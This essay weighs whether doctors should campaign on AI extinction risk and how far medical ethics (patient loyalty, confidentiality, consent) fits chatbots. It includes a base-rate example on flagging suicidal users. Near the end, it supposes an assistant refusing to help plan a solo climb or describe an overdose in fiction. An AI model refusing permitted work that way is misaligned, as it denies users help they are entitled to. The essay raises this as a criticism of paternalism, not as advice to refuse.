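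People have often told doctors to keep out of politics. In 2018, the National Rifle Association told them to "stay in their lane" on gun violence, and doctors who treat gunshot wounds replied, "This is our lane." Their experience with those injuries made this a good answer, but no doctor has comparable experience treating injuries caused by superintelligent AI.

Doctors have protected public health without engineering knowledge, but they relied on evidence that linked a cause to actual deaths, and they have no such evidence when they warn about AGI. Doctors who campaigned against cigarettes didn't know how to make one, but they had statistics on lung cancer. In 1854, the physician John Snow persuaded a London parish to take the handle off a water pump. He couldn't identify what in the water caused cholera, but he knew how many people had died and where they lived.

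The reply does show that doctors can help decide how to respond to a risk once others have given good reasons to take it seriously. Doctors have long experience of acting on incomplete evidence, preparing for rare disasters, and explaining frightening possibilities without causing panic. A thousand doctors' signatures are good evidence that worrying about AI is respectable, and Armitage lists encouraging other doctors to speak up among the statement's aims. But the signatures reveal little about how likely a catastrophe is, and readers would do better to ask the people who study and build these systems, though they disagree with one another.

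IPPNW also had connections that didn't depend on expertise. Chazov was a physician to Soviet leaders, and American and Soviet doctors could meet as colleagues while their governments distrusted each other. Doctors in the United States and China could one day help AI policy in the same way.

Doctors who campaign on AI could lose some of their moral and social authority if the public came to see them as taking sides on a disputed question about computers. Kellis (2025), in *Existential Health Care Ethics*, counts that authority as an advantage health professionals can use against global threats. Doctors also need it when they recommend a vaccine. The risk is small if they say plainly which parts of their warning about AI come from medicine.

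Kellis also warns health care about some of its possible allies. Much current thinking about extinction is connected with longtermism, a largely utilitarian philosophy that gives great weight to humanity's long-term future. Kellis objects that some longtermists care more about enabling "superior" future beings than about protecting vulnerable people alive today. Doctors who worry about AI don't have to settle that argument, because protecting their own patients is reason enough to want to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone.

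Lee and colleagues worry that treating campaigning against nuclear weapons as admirable but optional could endanger the public, and they suggest there is a case for using moral shame when so many lives are at stake. Using shame to get doctors to warn about AI would be a mistake. Well-informed people still disagree about how large the risk is, and if doctors sign a warning because colleagues would shame them otherwise, the public can't learn from it what doctors think.

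### Medical ethics as a model for a chatbot

Doctors could also influence general-purpose AI by contributing their professional ethics. Doctors have long experience with how an expert should treat a worried person who can't check the advice, and chatbot users are often in that position.

The duty to put the patient first applies fairly well to general-purpose AI. It supports the AMA's request to keep sponsors from influencing a chatbot's answers, and it explains why OpenAI is right to treat emotional reliance as a concern. A good therapist hopes the patient will eventually stop needing therapy, but a company that sells subscriptions benefits when users depend on its product.

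Medical confidentiality is harder to apply to general-purpose AI. The American Medical Association's *AI chatbots and mental health* points out that many people treat their conversations with a chatbot as private, although the company may keep them. A ban on reading these conversations would protect users but also stop developers from finding dangerous replies.

Doctors may break confidentiality when someone's life is in danger, but a chatbot that followed the same rule could report many people who aren't at risk. OpenAI estimates that about 1,500 of every million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Suppose a program detects 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. For every million users, it would flag 1,350 people who are at risk and nearly 10,000 who aren't, so only about 12% of its flags would be correct. That is acceptable for showing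 someone a helpline number, but not for sending the police to their home. A doctor who breaks confidentiality usually knows the patient, can ask more questions and has to justify the decision afterwards.

Medical consent is similarly hard to apply to chatbots. Before an operation, a surgeon explains the risks and alternatives, and the patient agrees to that particular procedure. Chatbot users typically accept a long set of terms once, and the company may later change the model. A chatbot could reasonably ask permission more often for a few important choices, such as whether it may read someone's medical records. If it asked before every answer, people would soon stop reading the requests, as doctors stop reading frequent alerts.

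Medical ethics also assumes that the person asking is a patient, and most people who use a general assistant aren't. A doctor may reasonably refuse a treatment that would do a patient more harm than good. If an assistant applied that standard to every request, it might refuse to help someone plan a solo climb or describe an overdose in a novel.

A larger problem is that a general-purpose assistant's work can harm people other than its user. Doctors can usually be loyal to their patient because treating one person seldom hurts anyone else. But an assistant also writes dismissal letters, prepares one parent's side of a custody dispute and looks for weaknesses in computer systems. If it always put its user first, it would help someone who wanted to make a biological weapon. Public health ethics may be a better guide for such requests than the ethics of treating individual patients, because doctors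 who decide on quarantines already have to weigh one person's freedom against the safety of the public.
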